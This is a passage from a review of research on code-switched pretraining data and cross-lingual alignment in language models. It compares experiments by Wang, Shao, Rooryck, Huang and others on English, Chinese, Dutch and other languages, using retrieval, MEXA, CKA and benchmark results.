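The control checks whether the damage came from the new documents being worse than the ones they replaced. The control set contains exactly the same new documents, but they replace unmixed documents instead of mixed ones. The model trained on it did as well as the original on all three measures, so the damage came from losing the mixed documents. Both tests offer about four options per question, so guessing would score roughly 25 per cent. The drop from 37.9 to 32.8 therefore removed about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

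Removing mixed documents probably changes the subject matter of the Chinese text as well as removing the mixing. Pages that mention Microsoft or CAR-T probably cover more science and technology than other Chinese pages, and so overlap more with the subjects of the English corpus. The perplexity test is also flawed, because Chinese Wikipedia articles often give foreign names in Latin letters. A model that has never seen English inside a Chinese sentence will predict those names badly even if it handles the rest of the Chinese well. A better experiment would keep the same documents and translate their English insertions into Chinese, which would remove the mixing without changing the subject matter.

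Wang and colleagues also trained separate models, each on data with only one kind of switching. Benchmark scores barely changed, so they compared perplexity instead. In the Chinese documents, replaced sentences lowered perplexity most, although they made up only 2 per cent of the mixed passages. Sentences with a translation beside them lowered it least in both languages. They suspect that when an idea appears in English and again in Chinese, the model attends less to the Chinese.

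### Adding synthetic mixed text

Natural code-switched text is too rare to scale up, so Wang and colleagues generated it. To switch languages between sentences, they translated whole sentences with a translation model. To switch words within a sentence, they had GPT-4o-mini produce examples from pairs of translated sentences, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to produce similar examples from text in one language. This should avoid the worst errors of dictionary replacement, because the smaller model translates each word in the context of its sentence.

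Inserting 300 million English tokens into the 600 million tokens of Chinese raised average accuracy on the two Chinese tests from 36.85 to 39.99 per cent. With more English than that, accuracy fell for all four kinds of switching, because more than 60 per cent of the Chinese sentences had been altered. When a model has so little Chinese to train on, a good share of it evidently has to stay intact. Annotating words, which leaves the original Chinese in place, still raised accuracy by 2.43 points when every sentence was altered.

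Inserting Chinese into English worked much better. English text was plentiful, so Wang and colleagues could alter a fifth of it and add up to 2 billion Chinese tokens, more than three times the original supply. Accuracy on the same two tests rose by as much as 10.14 points. Replacement improved results faster than annotation, as it had with natural switching in English. They then tested the main versions on twelve Chinese benchmarks:

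| Added Chinese | Chinese perplexity | Chinese accuracy | English accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 41.4 | 58.8 |
| 2 billion tokens of ordinary Chinese text | 29.0 | 43.0 | 59.3 |
| 100 million tokens, replacing English words | 38.5 | 43.1 | 59.3 |
| 2 billion tokens, replacing English words | 35.0 | 44.9 | 59.1 |
| 2 billion tokens, replacing English words and sentences | 34.1 | 45.7 | 59.4 |

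Adding 100 million tokens of mixed text matched adding 2 billion tokens of ordinary text. This twentyfold ratio is fragile because the ordinary text raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, so a small error in either score would change it a great deal. In the removal experiment, accuracy differed by a point between the original and control models, whose data differed only in which unmixed documents they contained, which gives a rough idea of the error. The advantage of mixed text over an equal amount of ordinary text, 45.7 against 43.0, is more reliable. It also held in a version with three added languages, where mixed text beat the same amount of ordinary text by 3.3 points in Chinese, 2.8 in Romanian and 0.7 in Bengali. However, English accuracy in that version fell from 58.1 to 56.1.

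Ordinary Chinese text gave clearly better perplexity, 29.0 against 34.1 (lower is better). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts typical Chinese prose word by word, which takes training on more of that prose, while answering a multiple-choice science question depends partly on reasoning that the model may have learned in English. Wang and colleagues suggest finishing with ordinary text to improve the perplexity, and a later experiment makes that look promising. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on English documents joined to their French translations. These models predicted text in a single language worse than models trained on the same documents separately. After a further 20 billion tokens of separate documents, they predicted it better than models trained only on separate documents.

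Mixed text also raised alignment, as measured by MEXA. The model with replaced words and sentences scored higher at every layer, with the largest gains in the early and late layers, where languages usually have more separate representations, as Kargaran and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding ordinary Chinese raised MEXA more slowly. The model with 2 billion tokens of ordinary text predicted Chinese better than the one trained on mixed text, but its Chinese was less closely aligned with English, so the gain from mixed text isn't simply a result of learning more Chinese.

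### A direct test of transfer

Better scores on Chinese benchmarks could come from better Chinese rather than from skills learned in English. To test for transfer, Wang and colleagues used the two models with 2 billion added tokens, one with ordinary Chinese and the other with replaced words and sentences. They fine-tuned both on English examples from XNLI, a task in which the model classifies the first of two sentences as implying the second, contradicting it or doing neither. The researchers then tested both models in English and Chinese.

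| Pretraining | English XNLI | Chinese XNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Chinese added | 80.46 | 67.31 |
| Mixed text added | 80.38 | 70.78 |

The models learned the task equally well in English, but the one with mixed pretraining was 3.47 points better in Chinese. XNLI has 5,010 test items per language, so chance in the choice of test items would typically shift such a difference by about 0.9 points. Variation between training runs is harder to judge, because Wang and colleagues give one score per setting and no spread over repeated runs for any test. The twelve benchmarks should be somewhat less affected by this variation, because they come from Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages*, which selected tasks whose scores vary little between random seeds.

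That selection does not include XNLI in Chinese. In a forum post titled *XNLI in Chinese is basically corrupted*, ZhangRC complained of incomprehensible sentences with some words left untranslated. The Hugging Face team agreed about the sample and replied that it had excluded the task because its signal was very poor. Garbled sentences would probably hurt both models alike, but a model trained on mixed text might cope better with leftover English words for reasons unrelated to transfer.

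If the result holds, mixed pretraining improved both alignment and transfer, but this doesn't show that alignment caused the transfer, because the training could have improved each separately. The two models' training data also differed in subject matter, since the mixed-in Chinese was translated from English educational pages and the ordinary Chinese came from Chinese pages. Testing whether this difference explains the gains requires translating whole English documents and adding them unmixed, a control that later experiments with small models include. In the t-SNE plots of Wang and colleagues, only replacement in English visibly changed how translated sentences overlapped, although annotation raised accuracy too. Such plots are weak evidence, but these suggest that mixed text can help in ways other than bringing sentence vectors together.

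### Balanced languages and a narrower definition

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar removal experiment but reaches a quite different conclusion. The researchers paired 60 billion tokens of English with 60 billion of German, Spanish or French, and trained a 1.35-billion-parameter model on each pair. They then removed all bilingual documents, about 2 per cent of the total, and trained again. They also trained one version with only the parallel documents put back, such as rental listings in two languages, and another with only the code-switched documents put back.

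The removal lowered the average BLEU score for translation from 22.3 to 9.8. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Restoring parallel documents raised the average to 20.2, while restoring code-switched documents raised it only to 12.4, although there were five times as many code-switched documents. Shao and colleagues call the contribution of code-switching minimal, but the results differ greatly between languages. The scores below are means over both directions of translation.

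| | All documents | No bilingual documents | Parallel put back | Code-switched put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20.4 | 9.8 | 19.2 | 9.8 |
| Spanish | 19.6 | 7.5 | 18.7 | 13.7 |
| French | 27.0 | 13.7 | 25.8 | 18.1 |

Code-switched documents recovered none of the loss in German, about a third of it in French and half of it in Spanish. (The six directions in the published table average 13.8 for these models, not 12.4.) The documents helped much less than parallel text, but their effect was "minimal" only in German.

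Other studies also find that translation depends on training with texts next to their translations. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports better translation when the training data keeps these pairs together than when it scatters the same texts. In *OpenSeal* (2026), a model for Southeast Asian languages, replacing true translations with unrelated text in the same languages lowered scores for translation out of English from 31.12 to 22.03 but did not significantly change XNLI scores. In the English–French and English–Swahili experiments of Huang, Lu and colleagues, joining documents to their translations did not consistently improve language understanding unless ordinary training followed.

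Shao and colleagues likewise found that performance on tasks other than translation hardly changed when the bilingual documents were removed. Some of those tasks could not have shown a loss because scores were already close to chance: 48 to 56 per cent on a paraphrase test where guessing gives about 50, and 23 to 25 per cent on German science questions with four possible answers. HellaSwag could have shown a loss, since scores in all three languages were well above chance, but they moved by half a point at most. However, the models tested on German had been trained on 60 billion tokens of it, enough that they would gain little from English. Wang and colleagues trained their models on a hundredth as much Chinese text.

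The alignment results differ in the same way. Shao and colleagues measured retrieval accuracy for 3,000 translated sentences and 2,000 translated words, with and without bilingual documents:

| Layer (0 to 23) | Sentences, with | Sentences, without | Words, with | Words, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.6 | 55.9 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| 12 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 68.7 | 55.1 |
| 23 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 25.5 | 18.4 |

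Sentences stayed almost as well aligned in the middle of the model, but word alignment fell 21 points at layer 6 and 14 points at layer 12. Translation requires exact words, so this loss is consistent with the collapse in BLEU. The weakened models preserved the general meaning but translated "kids" as the German word for "family". The measurements do not cover the models with code-switched documents put back, so they don't show how much word alignment those documents would restore.

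### What counts as code-switching

The two experiments removed very different kinds of text. Shao and colleagues define code-switched documents as those containing related content in two languages that is not a translation, such as an English article that quotes a song in Provençal. Wang and colleagues count text as code-switched when the foreign part is a translation, whether or not the original is also present. A sentence followed by its translation in brackets is therefore code-switching for Wang and colleagues but close to parallel text for Shao and colleagues. The synthetic replacements that worked so well also differ from natural web mixing as Shao and colleagues define it, because each inserted word means exactly the same as the word it replaced.

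Single foreign words mostly escape the filter of Shao and colleagues. They estimated the language of each sentence, averaged the estimates over the document to get shares $P_1$ and $P_2$, and examined a document further only if

$$H=-\left(P_1\log P_1+P_2\log P_2\right)>0.1 .$$

With natural logarithms, a document needs about 2 per cent of its text in the other language to pass the threshold. A French sentence that contains one English name still counts as French, so an article full of such names can score close to zero and stay in the "monolingual" corpus. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) notes that sentence-level classifiers often miss such small-scale mixing, and uses a word-by-word filter that removed about 48 million sentences from its Indonesian data alone. So the kind of word-level mixing that Wang and colleagues removed from half of their Chinese documents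 probably remained in the training data of all the models of Shao and colleagues. German, Spanish and French also share an alphabet and many words with English, which gives a model other ways to link the languages.

The results are therefore compatible. Mixed text seems to matter a lot when one language is scarce and written in a different script, and much less when both are plentiful and share an alphabet. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

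### Facts that did not cross over

Simply replacing words with their dictionary translations did not measurably help models share knowledge between English and Arabic, which use different scripts. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained 360-million-parameter models on equal amounts of the two languages and inserted invented facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, a known number of times in each. This let them estimate how much reading a fact in one language helps a model answer questions about it in the other. A score of 100 per cent means it helps as much as reading the fact in the language of the question. Ordinary training scored 0.9 per cent. The best of nine word-replacement settings scored 2.2 per cent, a difference well within the noise of single runs.

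The same technique worked very well on an artificial pair of languages. Gaber and colleagues made a copy of English with the same grammar and meanings but separate tokens. Without mixing, the transfer score was −2.6 per cent, effectively zero, and the vectors of matching tokens had an average cosine of 0.012. With heavy mixing, transfer rose to 71.8 per cent and the cosine to 0.691. Even the unmixed model had a CKA of 0.682 between the two copies, so it had learned much the same internal layout for both. This similarity did not help the model share facts between them until matching tokens had similar vectors.

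Mixing can therefore align two vocabularies and carry facts between them when every word has an exact counterpart. The method may have failed for Arabic because Arabic words often have no single English equivalent and dictionary translations don't depend on context. Gaber and colleagues did not report vector similarities for the mixed English–Arabic models, so it is unclear whether the languages failed to align or aligned without sharing facts. Wang and colleagues' Chinese results also suggest that factual knowledge transfers less readily than other abilities. Compared with the same amount of ordinary Chinese, their best mixture raised reasoning scores by 4.7 points but general knowledge scores by only 0.7.

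## Small models trained from scratch on English, Dutch and Chinese

Wang and colleagues trained each of their 1.5-billion-parameter models once, and their mixed and unmixed texts covered different subjects. Smaller models make it affordable to fix both problems. Rooryck and colleagues trained 64 of them, each in a little over two hours on a single graphics processor, so they could run every version of the experiment eight times with different random seeds. (A seed sets the model's starting values and the order in which it reads the documents.)

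Rooryck and colleagues entered BabyLM, an annual competition to train language models on about as much language as a child hears, which the organisers put at 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for models that split this budget between English, Dutch and Chinese. The organisers chose Dutch because it resembles English and uses the same script, and Chinese because it differs from English in both respects. Entrants may make about ten passes through their text during training. Rooryck and colleagues used the design of GPT-2, an early text generator, with about 98 million parameters, a fifteenth as many as the models in the web-text experiments.

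### Two versions of the same documents

The unmixed corpus is one-third each English, Dutch and Chinese, with every document in its original language. To make the mixed corpus, the researchers divided each language's documents into three equal parts. They had a large language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, insert foreign words into one part and translate about half of the sentences in another. They left the third part unchanged. Half of the altered English documents contain Dutch and the other half contain Chinese. The altered Dutch and Chinese documents are likewise split between the other two languages. The rewriting cost about $284.

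DeepSeek did not always follow instructions, so an automatic filter rejected passages that came back unchanged, entirely translated, or far too long or short. It accepted between 78 and 89 per cent of the passages with inserted words, but only about half of the passages from Chinese documents with translated sentences, mostly because DeepSeek had translated everything or nothing. The surviving passages may be simpler than the rejected ones, which could easily spoil the comparison, so Rooryck and colleagues dropped the same passages from the unmixed corpus. Both versions therefore have the same documents with the same gaps, and their lengths differ by about 1 per cent.

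Some models were trained on their corpus in random order. Others followed a curriculum, an order of training material from easy to hard. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2024) designed this curriculum in *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs* for models that had already been trained, to imitate how a language learner picks up words, then sentences, then full fluency. Rooryck and colleagues applied it from the start of training. Their curriculum models were trained ten times on the documents with inserted words, then ten times on the documents with translated sentences, and finally ten times on the unmixed documents. The shuffled models were trained on the same amount of text. Each order has its own unmixed baseline, so any effect of the order itself, or of restarting the learning rate at each stage, also appears in the baseline.

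### Retrieval results and what the controls rule out

The researchers tested retrieval on 997 FLORES sentences, and the scores below are averages over layers 6 to 11. Guessing would score 0.1 per cent. The last column is the average score on the competition's benchmark tasks.

| Training text | English–Dutch P@1 | English–Chinese P@1 | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmixed, shuffled | 78.5 | 5.4 | 46.44 |
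| Unmixed, curriculum order | 79.0 | 5.5 | 46.36 |
| Words and sentences switched, shuffled | 88.8 | 65.5 | 46.55 |
| Words and sentences switched, curriculum | 87.5 | 61.4 | 46.72 |
| Only words switched, shuffled | 85.5 | 48.1 | 46.59 |
| Only sentences switched, shuffled | 86.1 | 46.6 | 46.70 |
| Full translations appended, shuffled | 86.0 | 25.3 | 46.56 |
| Random foreign words, shuffled | 76.2 | 4.2 | 46.08 |

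Mixing the languages raised English–Chinese retrieval twelvefold, a gain of 60 percentage points. Chance differences between runs cannot explain this gain, because the eight runs of each version typically differed from their average by two points or less. Dutch–Chinese retrieval rose almost as much, from 4.5 to 54.5 per cent. English and Dutch share an alphabet and many similar words and were already well aligned, so they had much less room to improve.

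The random-word control tests whether inserting unrelated foreign words would have worked as well. In a third of the unmixed documents, the researchers replaced about 35 per cent of the longer words with foreign words drawn at random. (In Chinese documents they inserted the foreign words and left the original text in place.) In one of the resulting sentences, transduction "is a wisselkoersen term"; the Dutch word means "exchange rates". Both languages appeared in the same sentence about as often as in the training data with sensible insertions, but these models' Chinese retrieval was 4.2 per cent, slightly below the unmixed baseline. So the inserted word has to mean the same as the word it replaces. Alignment doesn't come from foreign words merely appearing near English ones, or from the extra noise making the model more robust.

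To test whether seeing the same content in both languages is enough, the researchers added a complete translation after each document in a third of the data, then dropped some documents to stay within the budget. For Dutch, this worked as well as switching only words or only sentences. For Chinese, it reached 25.3 per cent, about half of what either kind of switching achieved, although all three methods altered a third of the documents. Language models wrote both the translations and the switched text, so the style of machine-written text is unlikely to account for the advantage of switching. The control isn't perfect, because Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the translations and DeepSeek wrote the switched text.

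Rooryck and colleagues did not test why mixing worked better than placing a full translation right after the original, but the prediction task suggests an explanation. After reading "Rondo is a dorp in de VS staat", a model has to predict "Arkansas" from English and Dutch words together, so it helps to represent "dorp" in a form that works inside an English sentence. When a Chinese translation follows an English document, the model can predict the English half from English alone. In the Chinese half, it can use the matching English passage while still processing Chinese separately. Wang and colleagues similarly got faster improvement from replacing English words than from putting a translation beside them.

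Switching only words and switching only sentences worked about equally well, and combining them beat both by 17 points or more. The two kinds of switching may complement each other, but the gain may also come from the combined corpus having twice as many mixed documents, two-thirds of the total instead of one-third. A corpus with words switched in two-thirds of its documents might have done just as well, but nobody trained a model on one.

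### Sharpening an alignment that was already there

The unmixed models had more of a connection between English and Chinese than their retrieval score of 5.4 per cent suggests. When Rooryck and colleagues ranked all 997 candidates by similarity, the correct translation had a median rank of 105 in these models, against 499 for random guessing. For a typical sentence, the correct translation therefore ranked above about 90 per cent of the wrong ones. A model that can tell sentences about football from sentences about volcanoes, but cannot tell two football sentences apart, would produce this kind of result.

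The models had learned this much alignment without dictionaries, translations or deliberate mixing. Training on mixed text then moved the correct sentence above the hundred or so candidates still ranked ahead of it. The paper therefore describes the effect as sharpening an existing alignment rather than creating one.

This also explains why different measures give such different impressions of the same models. The next table compares curriculum models trained on unmixed and mixed text. The MEXA scores come from each model's best layer, and the other scores come from the layer where the model trained on mixed text retrieves best.

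| Measure | English–Dutch, unmixed → mixed | English–Chinese, unmixed → mixed |
|---|---|---|
| P@1 (%) | 84 → 91 | 7 → 68 |
| MEXA | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.07 → 0.61 |
| Cosine gap | 0.09 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.10 |
| CKA | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| Distance between centroids (lower is closer) | 0.33 → 0.36 | 0.53 → 0.48 |

P@1 and MEXA count a sentence only when its translation ranks first, so they stay near zero while the translation rises from 500th place to 100th, then increase sharply when it reaches first. CKA measures the overall arrangement of sentences, which was already fairly similar in the two languages and changes little when each Chinese sentence moves slightly closer to its own translation. Across both language pairs, CKA ranges only from 0.56 to 0.69 while retrieval ranges from 7 to 91 per cent, so a researcher who measured only CKA might reasonably have reported a small effect.

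The average representations of English and Dutch moved slightly further apart, even though individual sentences became easier to match between the languages. The distance between these averages is therefore a poor guide to alignment in this case.

The most informative measure depends on the task. If a task needs only the general subject of a sentence, the unmixed models may already have had most of the alignment it requires, and the rise from 7 to 68 per cent would then exaggerate the practical benefit.

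### Alignment after the mixing stops

Developers normally want a model that answers in one language, so training on code-switched text has to stop at some point. The technique would be of little use if alignment faded afterwards.

In the curriculum models, retrieval improved during both mixed stages and held steady through the final stage, which used only unmixed text. That stage made up a third of all training, used documents the models had not been trained on in any form, and began with the learning rate reset to its full value, so the models could have changed considerably. Their retrieval score for English and Chinese finished at 61.4 per cent, four points below that of the shuffled models, which trained on mixed text until the end. The final stage or the order of the earlier stages may have reduced alignment slightly, but most of it clearly remained.

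It is unclear how long the alignment would last under further training. The final stage used equal amounts of all three languages, whereas a commercial model might go on to be trained on billions of words of mostly English text, which could have a different effect.

### Words that were never inserted

Alignment could also have been limited to the words that DeepSeek inserted. A model might learn that "dorp" behaves like "town" but learn nothing about the thousands of Dutch words that never appeared in an English sentence.

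Rooryck and colleagues compared words that had been inserted into foreign sentences with words that had been neither inserted nor replaced. They matched 1,102 pairs by part of speech, number of tokens and frequency. For each word, they averaged the model's vectors over ordinary sentences from the original corpus, then ranked possible translations by similarity. Mixed training raised the median percentile rank of the correct translation by 0.064 for inserted words and 0.045 for the others, equivalent to rising 64 and 45 places in a list of 1,000 candidates. The gain for the other words was therefore about 70 per cent of the gain for inserted words.

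However, "never inserted" refers only to word-level switching. The same word could still have appeared in a translated sentence inside a foreign document, and the models in this comparison were trained on many such sentences. Repeating the test on the models trained with word-level switching alone would show how much alignment spreads from one word to another. Those models already exist, so this would take no new training.

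The researchers also compared each word's vector in the mixed and unmixed models, layer by layer. The vectors were very similar at the input, differed most in the early layers, and became more similar again later. Mixing apparently changed how the early layers process words in context more than it changed the stored vector for each word. Those layers process every word, so some of the effect plausibly spread to words that were never inserted. In the invented copy of English studied by Gaber and colleagues, by contrast, the vectors of matching tokens themselves became similar.

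### A second study with matched content

Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, ran a comparable experiment with more closely matched text across languages. They had large language models write 100 million words of English conversation between parents and children, then translate all of it into Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. For each pairing of English with another language, they trained GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters, with three seeds per condition. In the ordinary bilingual conditions, each conversation was entirely in one language. In the switched conditions, the language changed between or within sentences. Because all the Chinese was translated from the same kind of English conversation, differences in subject matter could not affect the result.

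The researchers measured alignment by calculating how well the models' cosine similarities for English and Chinese words correlated with people's ratings of how similar the words are in meaning. This is close to what Veitsman and colleagues call weak alignment. The correlation was 0.25 when each conversation's language was random, 0.30 when one parent always spoke English and the other always Chinese, 0.34 with sentence-level switching, and 0.35 with word-level switching.

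These results support the finding of Rooryck and colleagues that mixing improves English–Chinese alignment and that switching words and switching sentences help about equally. The improvement looks much smaller here, and the difference between 0.30 and 0.34 is not much larger than the variation between seeds. This is partly because a correlation with human ratings doesn't jump the way a ranking score does when a translation moves into first place. The unmixed models of Zeng and colleagues may also have been better aligned to begin with, because their English and Chinese conversations were so alike.

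Code-switching aligned the models' representations but made them worse at predicting ordinary Chinese. Their perplexity was 16.6 with switched words and 23.9 with switched sentences, compared with less than 10 for the bilingual models without switching. Because all of the switched models' training text was mixed, these results are a good argument for keeping some documents unmixed, as Rooryck and colleagues did.

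Neither study establishes that mixing works for English and Chinese in general. Huang and colleagues used a model of the same design and similar amounts of text, but inserted words from an automatically built dictionary. English-to-Chinese retrieval fell from 5.6 to about 2.7 per cent.

### Benchmark scores that hardly moved

The improvement in alignment barely raised the overall benchmark score. Shuffled mixed text gave the best retrieval of any version but raised the score only from 46.44 to 46.55, well within the variation between seeds. Under the curriculum, mixing raised it from 46.36 to 46.72. Rooryck and colleagues made all six pairwise comparisons among the four main versions, and only this one was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.016).

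Part of that difference arises because unmixed models did slightly worse with the curriculum than with shuffling. When mixed-text models trained with the curriculum are compared with shuffled unmixed models, which a developer would otherwise train, their advantage shrinks to 0.28 points and is no longer significant (p = 0.41). The experiment therefore supports using mixed text if a developer has already chosen this curriculum, but it does not show that combining the two beats ordinary training.

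All of these differences are small by the standards of the competition. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes an entry that scored 52.4, against 45.9 for the organisers' baseline, and ranked first when it was submitted. Edman and Fraser joined short texts into longer passages, had a language model shorten and translate them, and used a larger model that reads text one character at a time. They placed each English passage beside its Dutch and Chinese translations in the training text, hoping that the model would form an internal mapping between the languages. They didn't measure alignment, so it is unclear whether such a mapping formed or contributed to the score. Even the models that Rooryck and colleagues trained on random foreign words beat the baseline, with 46.08, so beating it isn't evidence that switching helps.

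Across the eight versions, alignment, as measured by retrieval, is barely related to benchmark scores. Models with appended translations retrieved 25.3 per cent of Chinese translations and scored 46.56 on the benchmarks, while shuffled mixed models retrieved 65.5 per cent and scored 46.55.

Rooryck and colleagues note that most of the curriculum's gain came from tasks with fine-tuning, where the average rose from 42.26 to 42.81, and suggest that the mixed models' representations may be more useful for new tasks. But it is hard to credit alignment for this gain, because the shuffled models' fine-tuning average rose by only 0.06 even though they had slightly better retrieval than the curriculum models.

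This is only weak evidence against the claim that alignment improves transfer, because the benchmark hardly tests transfer. Nearly every fine-tuning task trains and tests the model in the same language. A model that learns to classify Chinese sentences from Chinese examples doesn't need to use anything it learned from English. The exception is part-of-speech tagging, which trains the model on all three languages together, so even there it sees Chinese examples before the Chinese test.

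Alignment could still have helped indirectly. Each model was trained on only about 33 million words per language, so a model that could apply what it learned from English text to Chinese would have an advantage even on a purely Chinese task. The results show little sign of this. On BMLAMA, a test of factual knowledge, mixing lowered the average score from 21.60 to 19.87 per cent under shuffling and from 21.11 to 20.31 per cent under the curriculum. Neither drop was significant, but transfer of facts between languages should have raised the scores.

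Many of the other tasks were too hard to show any effect of switching. On four-choice reading comprehension questions, the models scored between 20 and 25 per cent, no better than guessing. They were also close to chance at choosing the right ending for a story and at answering school science questions. Zeng and colleagues left out fine-tuning tasks partly because models of this size often score near chance. Switching made little difference on the tests of grammar and English word meaning that they did use.

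Scores rose somewhat on tasks with more room for improvement. On SIB-200, which tests whether a model can identify the topic of a sentence, mixing raised the average from 71.85 to 73.33 per cent under shuffling and from 72.33 to 74.27 under the curriculum. Scores on a grammar test in English and Dutch also rose under both orders. These gains were statistically significant only without correction for the number of tasks, and Rooryck and colleagues singled out SIB-200 because it had the largest gain.

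Part-of-speech tagging is the only task in which examples in English and Dutch could help with Chinese. Shuffling raised Chinese accuracy from 89.67 to 90.56 per cent, a gain more than six times the standard error implied by the spread between seeds. English and Dutch accuracy scarcely changed. The gain may not reflect better transfer into Chinese, which had been the most isolated language, because it did not follow retrieval accuracy. Random foreign words raised Chinese accuracy to 90.02 per cent without improving alignment, while switching only sentences raised it to just 89.87 per cent despite a large improvement in alignment.

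Fine-tuning the existing models on the English SIB-200 examples and testing them on the Chinese ones would test transfer directly and need little compute. The benchmark includes SIB-200 in all three languages, and the models score above 70 per cent where guessing would give 14, which leaves plenty of room to detect transfer. Because each version has eight seeds and English–Chinese retrieval ranges from 4 to 66 per cent, the results would show whether models with better alignment also transfer the task better.

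## A similar experiment that failed for English and Chinese

Huang and colleagues entered the same competition as Rooryck and colleagues, used the same 12-layer GPT-2 design, and also compared training on mixed and unmixed text. Their English–Dutch models became better at matching sentences to translations, but their English–Chinese models became worse. English–Chinese was one of the two pairs that gained most in Rooryck and colleagues' experiment, so the two experiments conflict on whether code-switched training can align distant languages.

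### Replacing one word in ten

Each model was trained on English and either Dutch or Chinese, within the competition's word limit. A program replaced words with their dictionary translations, and the target was 10 per cent of all words.

The researchers took two ideas from studies of bilingual children. Children switch less as they become more proficient, so some models had a switching rate that declined during training. Bilingual speakers also tend to switch nouns, verbs and adjectives rather than words like "the" or "of", so for some models the program replaced only those three classes of word. Combining the two ideas gave four versions, each trained with three seeds. In the declining versions, training had four equal phases, with 90, 70, 40 and 0 per cent of the data open to switching. On average, half the data was open to switching, and the program replaced about a fifth of the words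 in that half, so it again replaced about 10 per cent of all words.

Huang and colleagues found translations by running word-alignment software on translated film subtitles, about 326,000 sentence pairs for Dutch and 504,000 for Chinese. They didn't use an existing language model because the competition limits all training data. The software estimates which words correspond from how often they occur in matching sentences. The program then always inserted the most probable translation, whatever the context.

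To test retrieval, the researchers ranked 1,000 candidate sentences by cosine similarity. Guessing would score 0.1 per cent.

| Training text | English to Dutch | Dutch to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | 13.9 | 14.9 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Constant rate, any word | 30.5 | 32.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Declining rate, any word | 20.2 | 22.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Constant rate, limited word classes | 21.5 | 22.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
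| Declining rate, limited word classes | 17.2 | 19.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

For Dutch, every version beat the unmixed baseline, and the crudest one won by 9 points. The declining versions may have lost some alignment during their final phase without mixing, although the curriculum models of Rooryck and colleagues kept most of theirs through a longer unmixed stage. Limiting the word classes leaves "the" and its Dutch equivalents untranslated. These words occur in nearly every sentence, so aligning them could considerably affect an average over words. Both explanations are guesses, because the retrieval scores cover only finished models.

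The Dutch gain extended beyond words that look alike. Huang and colleagues examined 5,285 English–Dutch cognates, which are words with a common origin and similar meaning. The model trained on unmixed text already gave similar vectors to words with near-identical spellings, such as "material" and "materiaal". Training on mixed text also brought the vectors closer for pairs that differ more, such as "answer" and "antwoord". Spelling still mattered a great deal, as its correlation with vector similarity fell only from 0.75 to 0.72.

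For Chinese, the already low score fell by about half in all four versions. Which words the program replaced, and when, made almost no difference.

### Closer to translations and to everything else

The average cosine similarity between English words and their Chinese translations rose more than it did for Dutch, but the similarity between randomly matched words also rose. Huang and colleagues conclude that the languages moved closer together but the model got no better at telling translations from other text.

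This describes the word results better than the sentence results. Only the two versions with limited word classes slightly raised the average similarity of translated sentences, but retrieval fell by the same amount in all four versions. Crowding alone would not change the ranking of candidates, so some wrong sentences must have become more similar to the query relative to the correct ones. Training must therefore have changed the arrangement of the vectors as well as how close together they are.

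Two further comparisons show that it did. One uses CKA to compare how the unmixed and mixed models arrange the same sentences. In the English–Dutch models, both languages kept much the same arrangement. In the English–Chinese models, English changed fairly little, but Chinese changed drastically.

The other is representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. *Representational geometry*, a paper on the method, explains its main attraction: *Representational geometry* points out that comparing two brain regions directly would require working out which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. RSA avoids this in much the same way as CKA, by comparing tables of how the items relate to each other within each system. If $D^{M}_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity of items $i$ and $j$ in system $M$, the score is the correlation between the two tables:

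$$\mathrm{RSA}(M,M')=\mathrm{corr}_{\,i<j}\left(D^{M}_{ij},\,D^{M'}_{ij}\right).$$

Huang and colleagues adapted this to translated words. They computed the cosine between each English word and its translation in each model, then compared the models' cosines using Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. For example, the English and Chinese words for "dog", "river" and "tax" might have cosines of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 in one model and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in another. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1, even though all three pairs are closer in the second model. If the second model's values were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the correlation would be −1. A low correlation therefore means that the models differ in which pairs are relatively close, which can't result from every cosine changing by the same amount.

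The English–Dutch models scored high for similarity to their baseline, and the English–Chinese models scored much lower. But the four mixed English–Chinese versions closely resembled one another on both RSA and CKA, so something common to all four rearranged the Chinese vectors. Neither measure shows whether a change is good or bad. The evidence that this change was harmful comes from retrieval and the models' performance in Chinese.

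### A collapse in Chinese grammar

On tasks without fine-tuning, the mixed models averaged 3.7 to 4.1 points below the baseline in Chinese. Roughly three-fifths of that loss comes from one of the nine tasks, ZhoBLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical Chinese sentence than to an ungrammatical one. Guessing scores 50 per cent. The baseline scored 76.0 per cent and the mixed models scored between 54.5 and 56.0, losing about four-fifths of the baseline's advantage over guessing. Scores on most of the other tasks could not have fallen this far, because the baseline was already close to chance on them.

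Grammar scores hardly changed for English in the same models or for Dutch in the English–Dutch models. Chinese scores fell behind early in training and never caught up. Even the models with a declining switching rate, which spent the last quarter of training on text without switches, finished at 55 or 56 per cent.

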